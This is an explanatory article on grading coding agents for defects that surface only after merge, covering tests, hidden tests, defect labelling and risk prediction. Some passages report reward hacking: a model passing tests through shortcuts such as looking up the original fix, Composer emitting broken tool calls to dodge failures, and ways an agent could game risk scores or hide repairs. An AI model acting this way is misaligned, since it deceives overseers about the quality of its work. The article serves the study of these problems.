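# Grading agent code for defects that appear only later: tests, mutation testing, static analysis, maintainability metrics and LLM reviewers as proxy rewards

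## Why agents are graded before their defects appear

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a software project's files, run commands and edit code until it declares its task finished. One run, from the instruction to the submitted code, is called an episode. Developers improve these agents largely through reinforcement learning: the agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward should measure how good the code is, but some defects appear only after people have run the code for weeks or months, and developers cannot delay training that long. To make the reward reflect those defects, they have to estimate them from what they can check when the code is submitted.

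Code usually enters a real project as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the maintainers can inspect and discuss. If they accept it, they merge it into the shared code that other people build on and run. A latent defect is a fault in the submitted code that no check run at submission has revealed. When it surfaces, somebody has to write a follow-up fix, a later change that repairs the defect. Human review before the merge catches some faults, but it is often limited. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a count in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

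### What the reward measures, and when

The usual reward comes from tests, short programs that call the code and compare what it returns with an expected value. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describes how to build this reward from a pull request that fixed a known issue in a public project. The team separates the fix from the tests that came with it and returns the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets a description of the issue, and when it submits its code, a script runs the tests and outputs pass or fail. The team accepts a script only if it fails the unrepaired project and passes the repaired one. Tests that the agent can read or run while it works are called visible, and those kept out of its reach until grading are called hidden.

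*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers and describes rewards built from compilation, test results, coverage (how much of the code the tests execute), similarity to a reference solution and learned models of human preference. It also explains why these signals are awkward to combine into one number. A program can pass its tests and still be insecure or unreadable, and the combined score depends on how the designer weights each signal. A machine can compute all of these signals immediately.

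Rewards from real users come slightly later. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions. Users react within about an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours. It updates the model this quickly because training works best on data from the current version, and older data makes it more likely that training pushes a behaviour past the point where it still helps. At that pace, a bug report that arrives after four months concerns a model several hundred versions old. Even quick repairs come many versions later, since half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced within thirty days of a merge came in the first week, which is enough time for about thirty versions.

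A late report is also hard to learn from. An episode can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a single reward for the whole run as a noisy signal of where it went wrong. After four months, other people have also edited the code around the fault. Meanwhile, the fault can affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests drawn from real repository histories, and agents that complete most requests singly completed only about half of the chains. The paper attributes this to failed verification rather than lost ability, because agents did not notice a mistake and built all their later work on it.

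The natural solution is to predict the defects. Many earlier changes have a known history, so a developer can record which of them later needed repair, fit a model that turns the scores available at submission into an expected number of defects, and reward the agent less when that number is higher. If *D* is the number of defects that eventually surface in a submission and *s* is its scores, the developer would like the reward to be −*D* but uses −E[*D* | *s*], which is based on the average outcome of past code with the same scores. A score used this way, in place of an outcome that nobody can measure in time, is a proxy reward. The whole argument for using it depends on the new code resembling the past code. When it does, the two rewards have the same mean, and the predicted one is less noisy because *D* depends partly on luck (whether anybody ever triggers the fault), which averaging removes.

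### A patch with a hidden fault

Suppose a program reads a timeout, in seconds, from its configuration:

```python
def read_timeout(cfg):
    return int(cfg["timeout"])
```

If the configuration has no such key, the function crashes. Someone asks the agent to make it return 30 in that case. The agent can see one test, and submits this:

```python
def read_timeout(cfg):
    try:
        return int(cfg["timeout"])
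    except Exception:
        return 30

def test_missing_timeout():          # the visible test
    assert read_timeout({}) == 30
```

The test passes. A test's oracle is whatever decides whether the program's output is right, and here it is a single expected value, 30, for a single input. But `except Exception` catches practically every error, not just the missing key. Suppose an operator enters `"300s"`, meaning five minutes. The original function would have stopped with an error, because `int` cannot read the trailing letter, and the operator would have corrected the entry immediately. The new function returns 30 without crashing or logging anything. Slow requests then fail occasionally, and months pass before an operator traces the failures to the configuration file.

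One correct fix is the line `return int(cfg.get("timeout", 30))`, which supplies the default and still raises an error for malformed values. Under the visible test, this fix and the faulty patch receive the same reward, even though the faulty patch also changes how the function handles bad input, which nobody asked for. An unrequested change in which inputs a function accepts, or in how it reports errors, is input/error-contract drift.

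The patch is ordinary. Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI-written code tends to fail quietly in this way, through swallowed exceptions and fallback values. Parris hypothesizes that training penalises crashes more than wrong results and so favours code that keeps running. Parris's scanner found 0.435 high-severity cases per file in 955 files attributed to AI, against 0.242 in 955 human control files. This is better evidence for the pattern than for the hypothesis. Parris designed the scanner around the failures the hypothesis predicts, each finding is a suspicious code pattern that may be harmless, and comparing finished files cannot show what in training produced them.

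### Validity on ordinary code

Two properties of a check need measuring before anyone uses it to reward an agent. The first is predictive validity, which is how well a score given at submission separates code that later needs fixing from code that does not, when nobody optimized the code for that score. The second is how much of that validity remains after an agent trains against the check. This depends on the check's gameability, which is how far an agent can raise the score without reducing the defects the score is meant to predict.

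A missed defect is faulty code that passes a check, such as the timeout patch that passes the visible test. A false alarm is sound code that a check penalizes. For example, a rule against every `except Exception` would cause false alarms on a server's outermost loop, where catching and logging everything is often right. These terms are safer than "false positive", which the Qwen Team uses for faulty code that passes, the reverse of medical usage. Both errors harm training, because missed defects reinforce bad behaviour and false alarms punish good behaviour.

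Many checks give a graded score, so someone has to choose a threshold for passing. A stricter threshold misses fewer defects but raises more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common way to summarize a check's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the check ranks a randomly chosen faulty change as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

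A check can have a high AUC even when most of the changes it flags are sound. Suppose 40 of 1,000 merged changes are faulty, and a pass/fail check flags 30 of the faulty ones and 96 of the 960 sound ones. In a random pair of one faulty and one sound change, the check flags the faulty change and passes the sound one with probability 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. It treats both alike in another 30% of pairs, which adds 0.15, so the AUC is 0.825. But only 30 of the 126 flagged changes are faulty, fewer than one in four, because sound changes far outnumber faulty ones. With the same flag rates, the AUC would still be 0.825 if half of all changes were faulty.

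### Validity under optimization

A check with a good AUC can lose its value as evidence once a developer uses it as the reward. For example, among patches that programmers wrote with no reward in view, passing the visible test for the missing timeout is decent evidence of a sound repair. Suppose 95 of every 100 passing patches supply a default for the missing key and 5 catch every exception. During reinforcement learning, the agent tries many patches on many tasks, and training strengthens the habit of writing catch-all handlers because they turn almost any crash into an ordinary return value. If 60 of every 100 passing patches catch every exception by the end, passing the unchanged test has become poor evidence of a sound repair, even though the pass rate may well have gone up.

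A high AUC on past code doesn't show that a score will work as a training reward. AUC is an average over code that people wrote, where patches on which score and outcome disagree may be too rare to affect it much. An agent under training can raise its score by writing better code or by finding those disagreements, and training reinforces whichever is easier. The prediction E[*D* | *s*] can fail for the same reason. It is the right average for past code with scores *s*, but the trained agent's code with the same scores may fail far more often.

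*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this gap. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, roughly the agent before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. In one test case, a traffic simulator, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down when an agent optimizes for speed. The definition sets no limit on how much the proxy and true reward can disagree about behaviour the base policy never shows. Predictive validity is still useful, because Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimizing the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and a stronger original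 correlation allows a smaller penalty.

The idea is older than coding agents. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise; extreme values of the measure can lie outside the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal; intervening can cut the causal link between measure and goal; and an agent with different goals can exploit the measure. The paper places perverse incentives under the fourth mechanism, and the timeout patch belongs there because the agent had a reason to make the test pass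 and found an easier way to do so than writing a correct function.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a large reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would) in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold standard. They then trained other reward models on those scores to serve as proxies. As optimization against a proxy continued, the gold score rose and then fell. When the optimizer draws many answers and keeps the one that the proxy ranks highest, the gain in gold score follows *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β are fitted constants and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original's. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to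 zero at twice that value. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and advised caution in extrapolating to stronger ones.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. For a code check, that tail consists of the rare patches that score perfectly and fail disastrously. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward can rise with the proxy at first and then fall. The limits of what any policy can do can force the path of steepest proxy gain to turn in a direction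 that lowers the true reward.

The amount of data used to train a proxy also limits how much optimizing against it can help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log *M*, *K*}, where *M* is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimization brings no further gain and risks a loss. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the paper's upper bound on the gain by only about a tenth. The paper studied pairs of chat answers, so this figure does not transfer to a defect predictor, but the result is a reason to doubt that a few thousand known repairs could support heavy optimization.

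The Qwen Team found that when a coding model was trained by reinforcement learning on test results, its pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passing runs relied on shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. With those runs counted as failures, performance dropped sharply late in training. Across three benchmarks, 28.6% of the model's runs passed the tests while using a shortcut. With a monitor that penalized shortcuts during training, that figure was 0.6%, and passes without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Jackson and colleagues report that their training pipeline discarded episodes with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

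The Qwen Team holds that developers must keep rebuilding verifiers as agents improve, but it counted illegitimate ways to pass, which are only indirect evidence about latent defects. A patch copied from the project's own repair may be sound, and an agent that takes no shortcuts can still write the handler that swallows `"300s"`. Measuring how much validity a check keeps requires training an agent against it and then following what happens to the code.

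## How later defects are counted, and what predicts them at merge

To learn whether a check predicts later defects, researchers need many past changes, each labeled faulty or sound. Projects don't record these labels, so researchers reconstruct them from the commit history. A commit is one recorded set of edits, and a pull request contains one or more commits. Every method of reconstructing the labels gets some wrong, and a model trained on them learns the errors too.

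### Tracing a fix back to its cause

The standard method for finding the commit that introduced a bug is the SZZ algorithm, published by Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller in 2005. It starts from a commit that fixed a bug, usually recognizable from its message or a linked bug report, and takes the lines that the fix deleted or replaced. For each line, it uses `git blame` to find the last earlier commit that changed it, and labels that commit as the one that introduced the bug.

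If nobody else changes the function before somebody narrows the timeout patch's `except Exception`, SZZ correctly traces the line back to the agent's commit. But if a colleague has already moved `read_timeout` into another file, the colleague's commit is the last one to have changed the line, so SZZ labels the harmless move as faulty and the agent's patch as sound.

A refactoring is an edit that reorganizes code without changing what it does. In *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025) found at least one refactoring in 41.3% of the commits they studied. In one of their examples, the last commit to touch a buggy line had only moved it from another file. In another, the line had changed only because someone renamed a variable. RA-SZZ, a variant of SZZ, skips refactorings but recognizes only 13 of more than 90 kinds. With a more complete detector, Niu and colleagues corrected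 the labels of 355 commits in a benchmark dataset. Two of the six prediction models they tested performed better with the corrected labels, and the other four showed no significant difference.

The correction assumes that a properly executed refactoring introduces no bugs, but programmers sometimes leave one half finished. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commit that moves `Config.java` to a new package while `ApiServer.java` still imports it from the old one. The program no longer compiles. The natural repair edits the import line, so SZZ would label the commit that added that line, perhaps years earlier, as the source of the bug and count the commit that moved the file as sound. SZZ also has nothing to trace when a repair only adds lines, such as a check that the original programmer forgot.

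A company can avoid some of this by having people identify what caused each failure. At Meta, engineers review every severe incident and identify what triggered it. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, used those decisions as labels and described the labels in nearly all other published work as noisy by comparison. However, Meta's labels cover only failures serious enough to warrant an investigation.

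### Linking a change to its follow-up fix

Another approach starts with merged pull requests and looks for later fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose study also supplied the timing of early repairs above, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents in 891 popular repositories, with 5,044 human pull requests for comparison. They counted a later pull request as a candidate fix if it merged in the same repository within 30 days, had the task type "fix", and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored shared edits to files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs.

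Of the 4,505 agent merges followed by a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a candidate fix. Many of these links are coincidences, since a frequently edited file also receives fixes for unrelated problems. Two people therefore checked a sample of 50 pairs, and a language model checked the rest, to see whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. This left 4.5% of the merges with a verified fix, about one in five of those with a candidate. A human recheck confirmed 54 of 60 pairs that the model had marked as direct fixes.

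Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human merges using the same end date for both groups. Over that shared period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents and people may receive different tasks even in one repository, so some of the gap could come from the tasks rather than the quality of the work.

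This method would count the timeout patch as sound, because tracing its symptoms to the cause takes months. It also misses repairs made in a different file or included in a pull request for a new feature, so 4.5% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all defects. Some bugs stay hidden for much longer than a month. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs open-source programs on generated inputs. The median time from a bug's introduction to its repair was 324 days, although developers typically fixed a bug within two days of its detection. A 30-day window would have missed more than half of those bugs.

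A longer window finds more defects, but the labels arrive later and describe an older agent. It also leaves the label open to manipulation, because agents wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own merges. An agent penalized for follow-up fixes could learn to hide its repairs inside feature requests.

### Following individual lines

Survival analysis doesn't need a fixed time window. It measures how long each line of code lasts after merging before someone changes or deletes it. A line still intact when the data end counts as having survived at least that long. The usual result is a hazard ratio, the rate at which lines in one group are changed or deleted divided by the rate in the other.

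It is difficult to decide when a line of code should count as dead. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) tracked 32.5 million lines in 120 repositories. The median line lived 1.3 years if every moved or rewritten line counted as dead, but 3.0 years if lines were followed through moves and rewrites. About a quarter of lines disappeared with their whole file or in a large deletion, which usually reflects a decision about a feature and has little to do with whether the line was correct.

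*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) therefore separated changes to lines by purpose. The study followed 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the commit that changed or deleted each line as a bug fix, a refactoring, a new feature and so on. Overall, agents' lines were changed or deleted at about the same rate as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). Xia and Miller then fitted a competing-risks model, because a line deleted in a refactoring can no longer be changed in a bug fix. In this model, agents' lines underwent corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals) at a 46% higher rate than human lines, with a wide interval of 2% to 108%. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. These percentages overstate the number of faulty lines, since a repair often rewrites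 sound lines around the fault.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion about agents. Across 215 repositories, agents' lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of human lines in the same repository. Of the commits that changed agents' code, 35.6% were corrective, against 32.5% for human code, a negligible difference. They suggest that differences in units, periods and classifiers may explain why the studies disagree, but they did not test this.

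The classifier alone can create a difference between agents' code and human code. Rahman and Shihab sorted commits by keywords in their messages, including "auth" for security work. When they also searched inside longer words, "auth" matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This raised the measured share of preventive work on agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%. They did not validate their final classifier against human judgement, and they warn against reading its corrective shares as defect rates. The other two studies looked more directly for repairs and found more of them after agents' changes, but the lower end of each study's interval is only just above no difference. Agents' code probably needs somewhat more fixing than human code, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

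### Acceptance as a label

All of these labels arrive late. Maintainers often decide within a day whether to merge a change, so their decision could serve as an earlier substitute. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined these decisions on 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of those they closed. The merge rate rose with the agent's track record in the repository, from 31–37% to 70%, and with how readily the repository had merged other pull requests from any coding agent, from 33% to 84%. Fixes with tests were merged no more often than fixes without them.

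Acceptance is therefore a confounded label. A model trained on it would learn which projects trust which agents, and could predict merges well without learning much about code. Qi and colleagues also ran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine gave no significant gain or worsened performance. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered, as the timeout patch does with `"300s"`.

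The merge decision also distorts the other labels. A rejected change never runs in the project, so nobody learns whether it would have failed. The follow-up and survival studies therefore cover only merged code, but an agent in training writes a lot of code that no maintainer would accept. A predictor fitted to merged changes has to extrapolate to that code.

### What the merge record shows

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined whether four signals visible at merge could have identified the 4.5%: time under review, number of commits, amount of code changed after the agent's first push, and number of review items. Across all repositories, merges with and without a verified fix were nearly identical on these signals. The largest difference was that merges that later needed a fix had slightly fewer review items, which converts to an AUC of about 0.62. The AUC for commit count is 0.51, almost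 no better than chance.

Within a repository, and with the number of files held constant, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. Pooling the repositories had hidden this association, probably because projects differ so much in how they use commits. A tenfold difference is extreme, since the typical agent pull request has one to four commits. On the same fitted curve, doubling the number of commits multiplies the odds by about 1.7. A plausible reason is that changes that take many attempts are difficult, and difficult changes are more likely to contain mistakes.

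All four signals describe the process that produced the change. None comes from running the code, analysing it or having a model look for faults in it, so their weakness is not evidence of how well tests, static analysers or LLM reviewers would have predicted the same fixes.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suspect that the better evidence is in the code itself, and they cite an AUC of 0.671 from the first version of Rahman and Shihab's paper. That model used the words in the code to predict whether anyone would modify it for any reason. Modification is a poor proxy for a defect because people often edit sound code to add features. In the revised study, 79.7% of the files that agents had changed were edited again by the end of 2025. The revised model reaches an AUC of about 0.70, but a simple regression on the file's size and its number of recent changes reaches 0.78. The word-based model was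 also barely better than chance at predicting which lines would change (0.546).

### Just-in-time defect prediction

Researchers were predicting faulty changes from this kind of information long before coding agents existed. Just-in-time defect prediction scores each commit as it arrives, usually with a model trained on SZZ labels. Its standard inputs are 14 features that Kamei and colleagues assembled in 2013. The table groups these features and lists ways an agent could lower a commit's predicted risk without writing better code.

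| Group | What the features measure | How an agent could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems, directories and files changed, and how evenly the edits spread over them | Put new code in one file instead of where it belongs |
| Size | Lines added and deleted, and the length of the file beforehand | Leave out input checks and tests |
| Purpose | Whether the change repairs a defect (repairs often introduce new ones) | Describe a repair as an improvement |
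| History | How many people changed the files, how often and how recently | Very little, since the task largely decides which files need editing |
| Experience | The author's earlier changes, overall, recently and in this subsystem | Nothing within an episode |

Later models also read the commit message and the changed code. Hesamolhokama and colleagues also maintain a graph of the whole project, so that their model can connect a moved file to the code that still refers to it. On 11 Apache projects, with commits arriving in sequence as they would in practice, the model reached an AUC of 0.809, the highest of the seven methods they compared. However, they cite an earlier finding that a model with a single feature, based on how much code a change touches, can match complex ones.

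Published accuracy also depends on how researchers divide their data into training and test sets. Gurov predicted when lines would be removed and measured concordance, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the two sets contained lines from different files, and 0.72 when the model was trained on earlier data and tested on later data. The difference arose mainly because lines added by the same commit tend to be kept or removed together, and splitting by file can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A predictor meant for new code should therefore be tested on data from after its training period.

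One such model, Meta's Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely a proposed change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a severe incident. Meta has used it in production to hold back the riskiest changes when fewer engineers are available to respond, such as during holidays. Abreu and colleagues tested several versions on about 181,000 changes, of which 305 had caused a severe incident. A regression on about a dozen features, including earlier incidents in the same file, caught 27.9% of the incidents by holding back the riskiest 10% of changes. A language model trained on Meta's past changes and then on their outcomes caught 42.3% at the same threshold, but only 22.6% without the training on outcomes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Prime Video, found that language models worked well for extracting features from a change but predicted its risk less accurately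 than models built on such features.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company now uses the score to decide which changes, including those written by AI, can merge without human review. Changes from some trusted automated sources qualify if the score places them in the safer half, while changes from others must fall in the safest fifth. A language model must then also approve the change. Changes that went through this system caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. That is reassuring about the system, but it doesn't measure the score's accuracy, because the system selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble.

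### How often a flag is right

At the 4.5% rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified, 45 of every 1,000 merged changes are faulty. A check that flags 70% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones will flag

- 0.70 × 45 = 31.5 faulty changes, and
- 0.20 × 955 = 191 sound ones.

About 14% of the changes it flags are defective (31.5 of 222.5). To raise that to half while catching the same defects, it could flag only 3.3% of sound changes.

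The check is still informative, because a flag raises the probability of a defect from 4.5% to 14% and a pass lowers it to 1.7%. A reward based on expected defects would subtract 0.14 for a flagged change and 0.017 for an unflagged one, which reflects how weak the evidence is. Treating every flag as a failure would penalize about six sound changes for each faulty one, and the agent would learn to avoid whatever triggers the flag.

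The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on what counts as a defect. With the same flag rates, 51% of flags would be correct if every candidate fix counted as a defect, and 26% would be if the 30-day window missed half of all defects, making the true rate 9%. For severe incidents, at Meta's rate of 0.17%, about 0.6% would be correct. When Meta's best model held back the riskiest tenth of changes, about one in 140 of those changes had caused a severe incident.

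### Why these features make a poor reward

A just-in-time score would be easy to game. Without changing the code, an agent can combine its commits into one before submitting, which removes the strongest signal that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. It also writes its own commit message, so it could influence a model like Meta's, whose inputs included the change's title and the author's description of how they tested it. Developers at Meta face a similar temptation, since Meta shows them why their change was scored as risky and what they could do to lower the score.

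The features that an agent can't change are little help in comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent in training tries the timeout task eight times, and the algorithm favours the attempts that score above the rest. Every attempt edits the same function in the same project, so the file's history adds the same amount to each score and cancels out when they are compared. Much of the accuracy of these models comes from differences in risk between files and projects, which are no use for separating good attempts from bad ones here. A score with an AUC of 0.81 across a project's commits could therefore be close to useless for ranking the eight attempts.

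That leaves mainly the features the agent controls, and these can mispredict defects. The faulty timeout patch adds four lines to the function, so a penalty on size would happen to favour the one-line fix. But a more careful fix that also gives the operator a clear error message for `"300s"` takes about five lines, and the same penalty would rank it below the faulty patch, which hides the error.

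These scores are better suited to deciding which code to check more closely. Kato and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether a project had introduced a vulnerability on a given day, which was true of 2.28% of the days in their data. Its AUC was only 0.74. In a simulation, they used its predictions to decide when to run additional sessions of fuzzing, which tests a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Their best strategy needed about 92 additional sessions for each vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that ignored the predictions. A developer training an agent could likewise use a risk score to choose which submissions get the most resource-intensive checks, and leave it out of the reward.

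## Hidden tests

A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, so an agent can't pass it by combining commits or rewording a message. But if the agent can read the test, it can write code that works only on the test's inputs. The usual precaution is to withhold the tests that decide the reward until the agent has submitted its code.

### Turning a merged fix into hidden tests

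Most hidden tests come from bugs people have already fixed. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. It separates each merged fix from the tests that came with it, much as the Qwen Team does to build its training tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two kinds of test that decide the result. A fail-to-pass test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, and checks that features that already worked still do. The agent sees neither the fix nor these tests, and it succeeds only if its code passes every test.

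The fail-to-pass condition shows that a test can tell the original program from the developers' repair, but it is little evidence of how the test handles other repairs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that such a test may cover only one example of the behavior requested in the issue, or depend on details of the developers' repair that are not in the issue.

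Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding model with reinforcement learning on about 1,500 tasks built from real projects. A language model wrote each task's issue, reference repair and fail-to-pass tests, and the projects' existing tests served as pass-to-pass tests. The agent never saw the new tests or their results while it worked.

### The timeout patch under hidden tests

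Suppose the hidden tests for `read_timeout` include the first two below, and perhaps the third:

```python
def test_missing():
    assert read_timeout({}) == 30

def test_valid():
    assert read_timeout({"timeout": "60"}) == 60

def test_malformed():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        read_timeout({"timeout": "300s"})
```

| Test | Original function | Faulty patch | One-line fix |
|---|---|---|---|
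| Missing key | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Valid value | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Malformed value | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |

Only the malformed value, `"300s"`, exposes the faulty patch. The original function already raises an error for that value, so a test for it passes before the fix and can't be a fail-to-pass test. The developer who wrote the one-line fix had little reason to add such a test, because the fix doesn't change how the function handles malformed values. The faulty patch will therefore get the full reward unless a test for a malformed timeout already existed and the grading script runs it.

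The same applies to any unintended change in which inputs the code accepts or which errors it raises. A test that checks only behaviour that should have stayed the same passes on the original code, so it can't be one of the fail-to-pass tests, which check what the fix was supposed to change. Catching these unintended changes therefore depends on how thoroughly people had tested the project beforehand.

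### Faulty patches that pass

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a real SWE-bench task. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The function that starts that program accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The hidden test used a password that was already text, so 25 agent patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail for anyone whose configuration stored the password as a number.

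To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for quality. Some tests ran code related to the repair that the existing tests did not run. For others, the model first wrote plausible but wrong versions of the developers' repair, then wrote tests that rejected them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or 19.8%. The highest-scoring agent's share of tasks solved fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

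Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with tests that required details of the developers' repair, and they corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. When they excluded those 53 tasks, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15%. An earlier set of additional tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Estimates of how many faulty patches pass therefore depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers look for faults.

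Wu and colleagues also review PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' available tests, rather than only the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 faulty patches. PatchDiff then compared each patch with the developers' repair on generated inputs and found suspicious differences in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the wider set of tests. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. In many cases, nobody had specified what the program should do with the input.

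Tests in training data can also leave large gaps. Kim and colleagues extracted the stated requirements from their training tasks and looked for a grading test that matched each one. Depending on the training round, only 28% to 38% of requirements had a match. An agent could ignore most of the requirements without failing a test written to check them, although some may have been tested indirectly.

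*SWEPatchTest* (2026) examined whether tests that meet the fail-to-pass condition also classify other patches correctly. It had language models write tests for 619 tasks and ran those tests against pools of correct and incorrect patches. With the best configuration, the tests failed before the developers' repair and passed after it on 59% of tasks. They also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every incorrect one on only 9%. This standard is demanding, since one misclassified patch fails the whole task, and the labels came from the benchmarks' own tests, which are sometimes wrong. But the size of the drop shows that a test can detect one known repair and still misclassify other patches.

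Sometimes the tests are adequate, but the script parses their output incorrectly. According to Wu and colleagues, fixing the faults that UTBoost reported in the log parser changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified, without adding any tests.

### Sound patches that fail

If the developers had stored the default timeout in a constant called `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` and imported it in their test, the test would stop with an import error and the agent would get no reward, even though its one-line fix behaves correctly. This happened in a SWE-bench task for Pylint, a program that checks Python code, where the tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentioned.

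OpenAI gave flawed tests as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked features that the task description didn't request. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three bugs.

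OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so 59.4% is far higher than the rate in the benchmark as a whole. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark's 500 if no others were flawed. The hidden tests did better in a much smaller check for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), in which maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue, though with so few issues the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a fifth.

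OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers judged low test coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents supervised by humans judged it to be the main problem in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the initial screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests fail fewer attempts. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

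In training, overly strict tests reward an agent for guessing the names and designs the developers chose. Correct repairs that use different ones get no reward, so the agent also learns less about correctness.

### Rejected patches and later defects

METR also asked whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed patches by five models, along with human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, and METR used this rate to adjust for inconsistency in their decisions. Even after that adjustment, they would have merged only about half of the model patches that passed.

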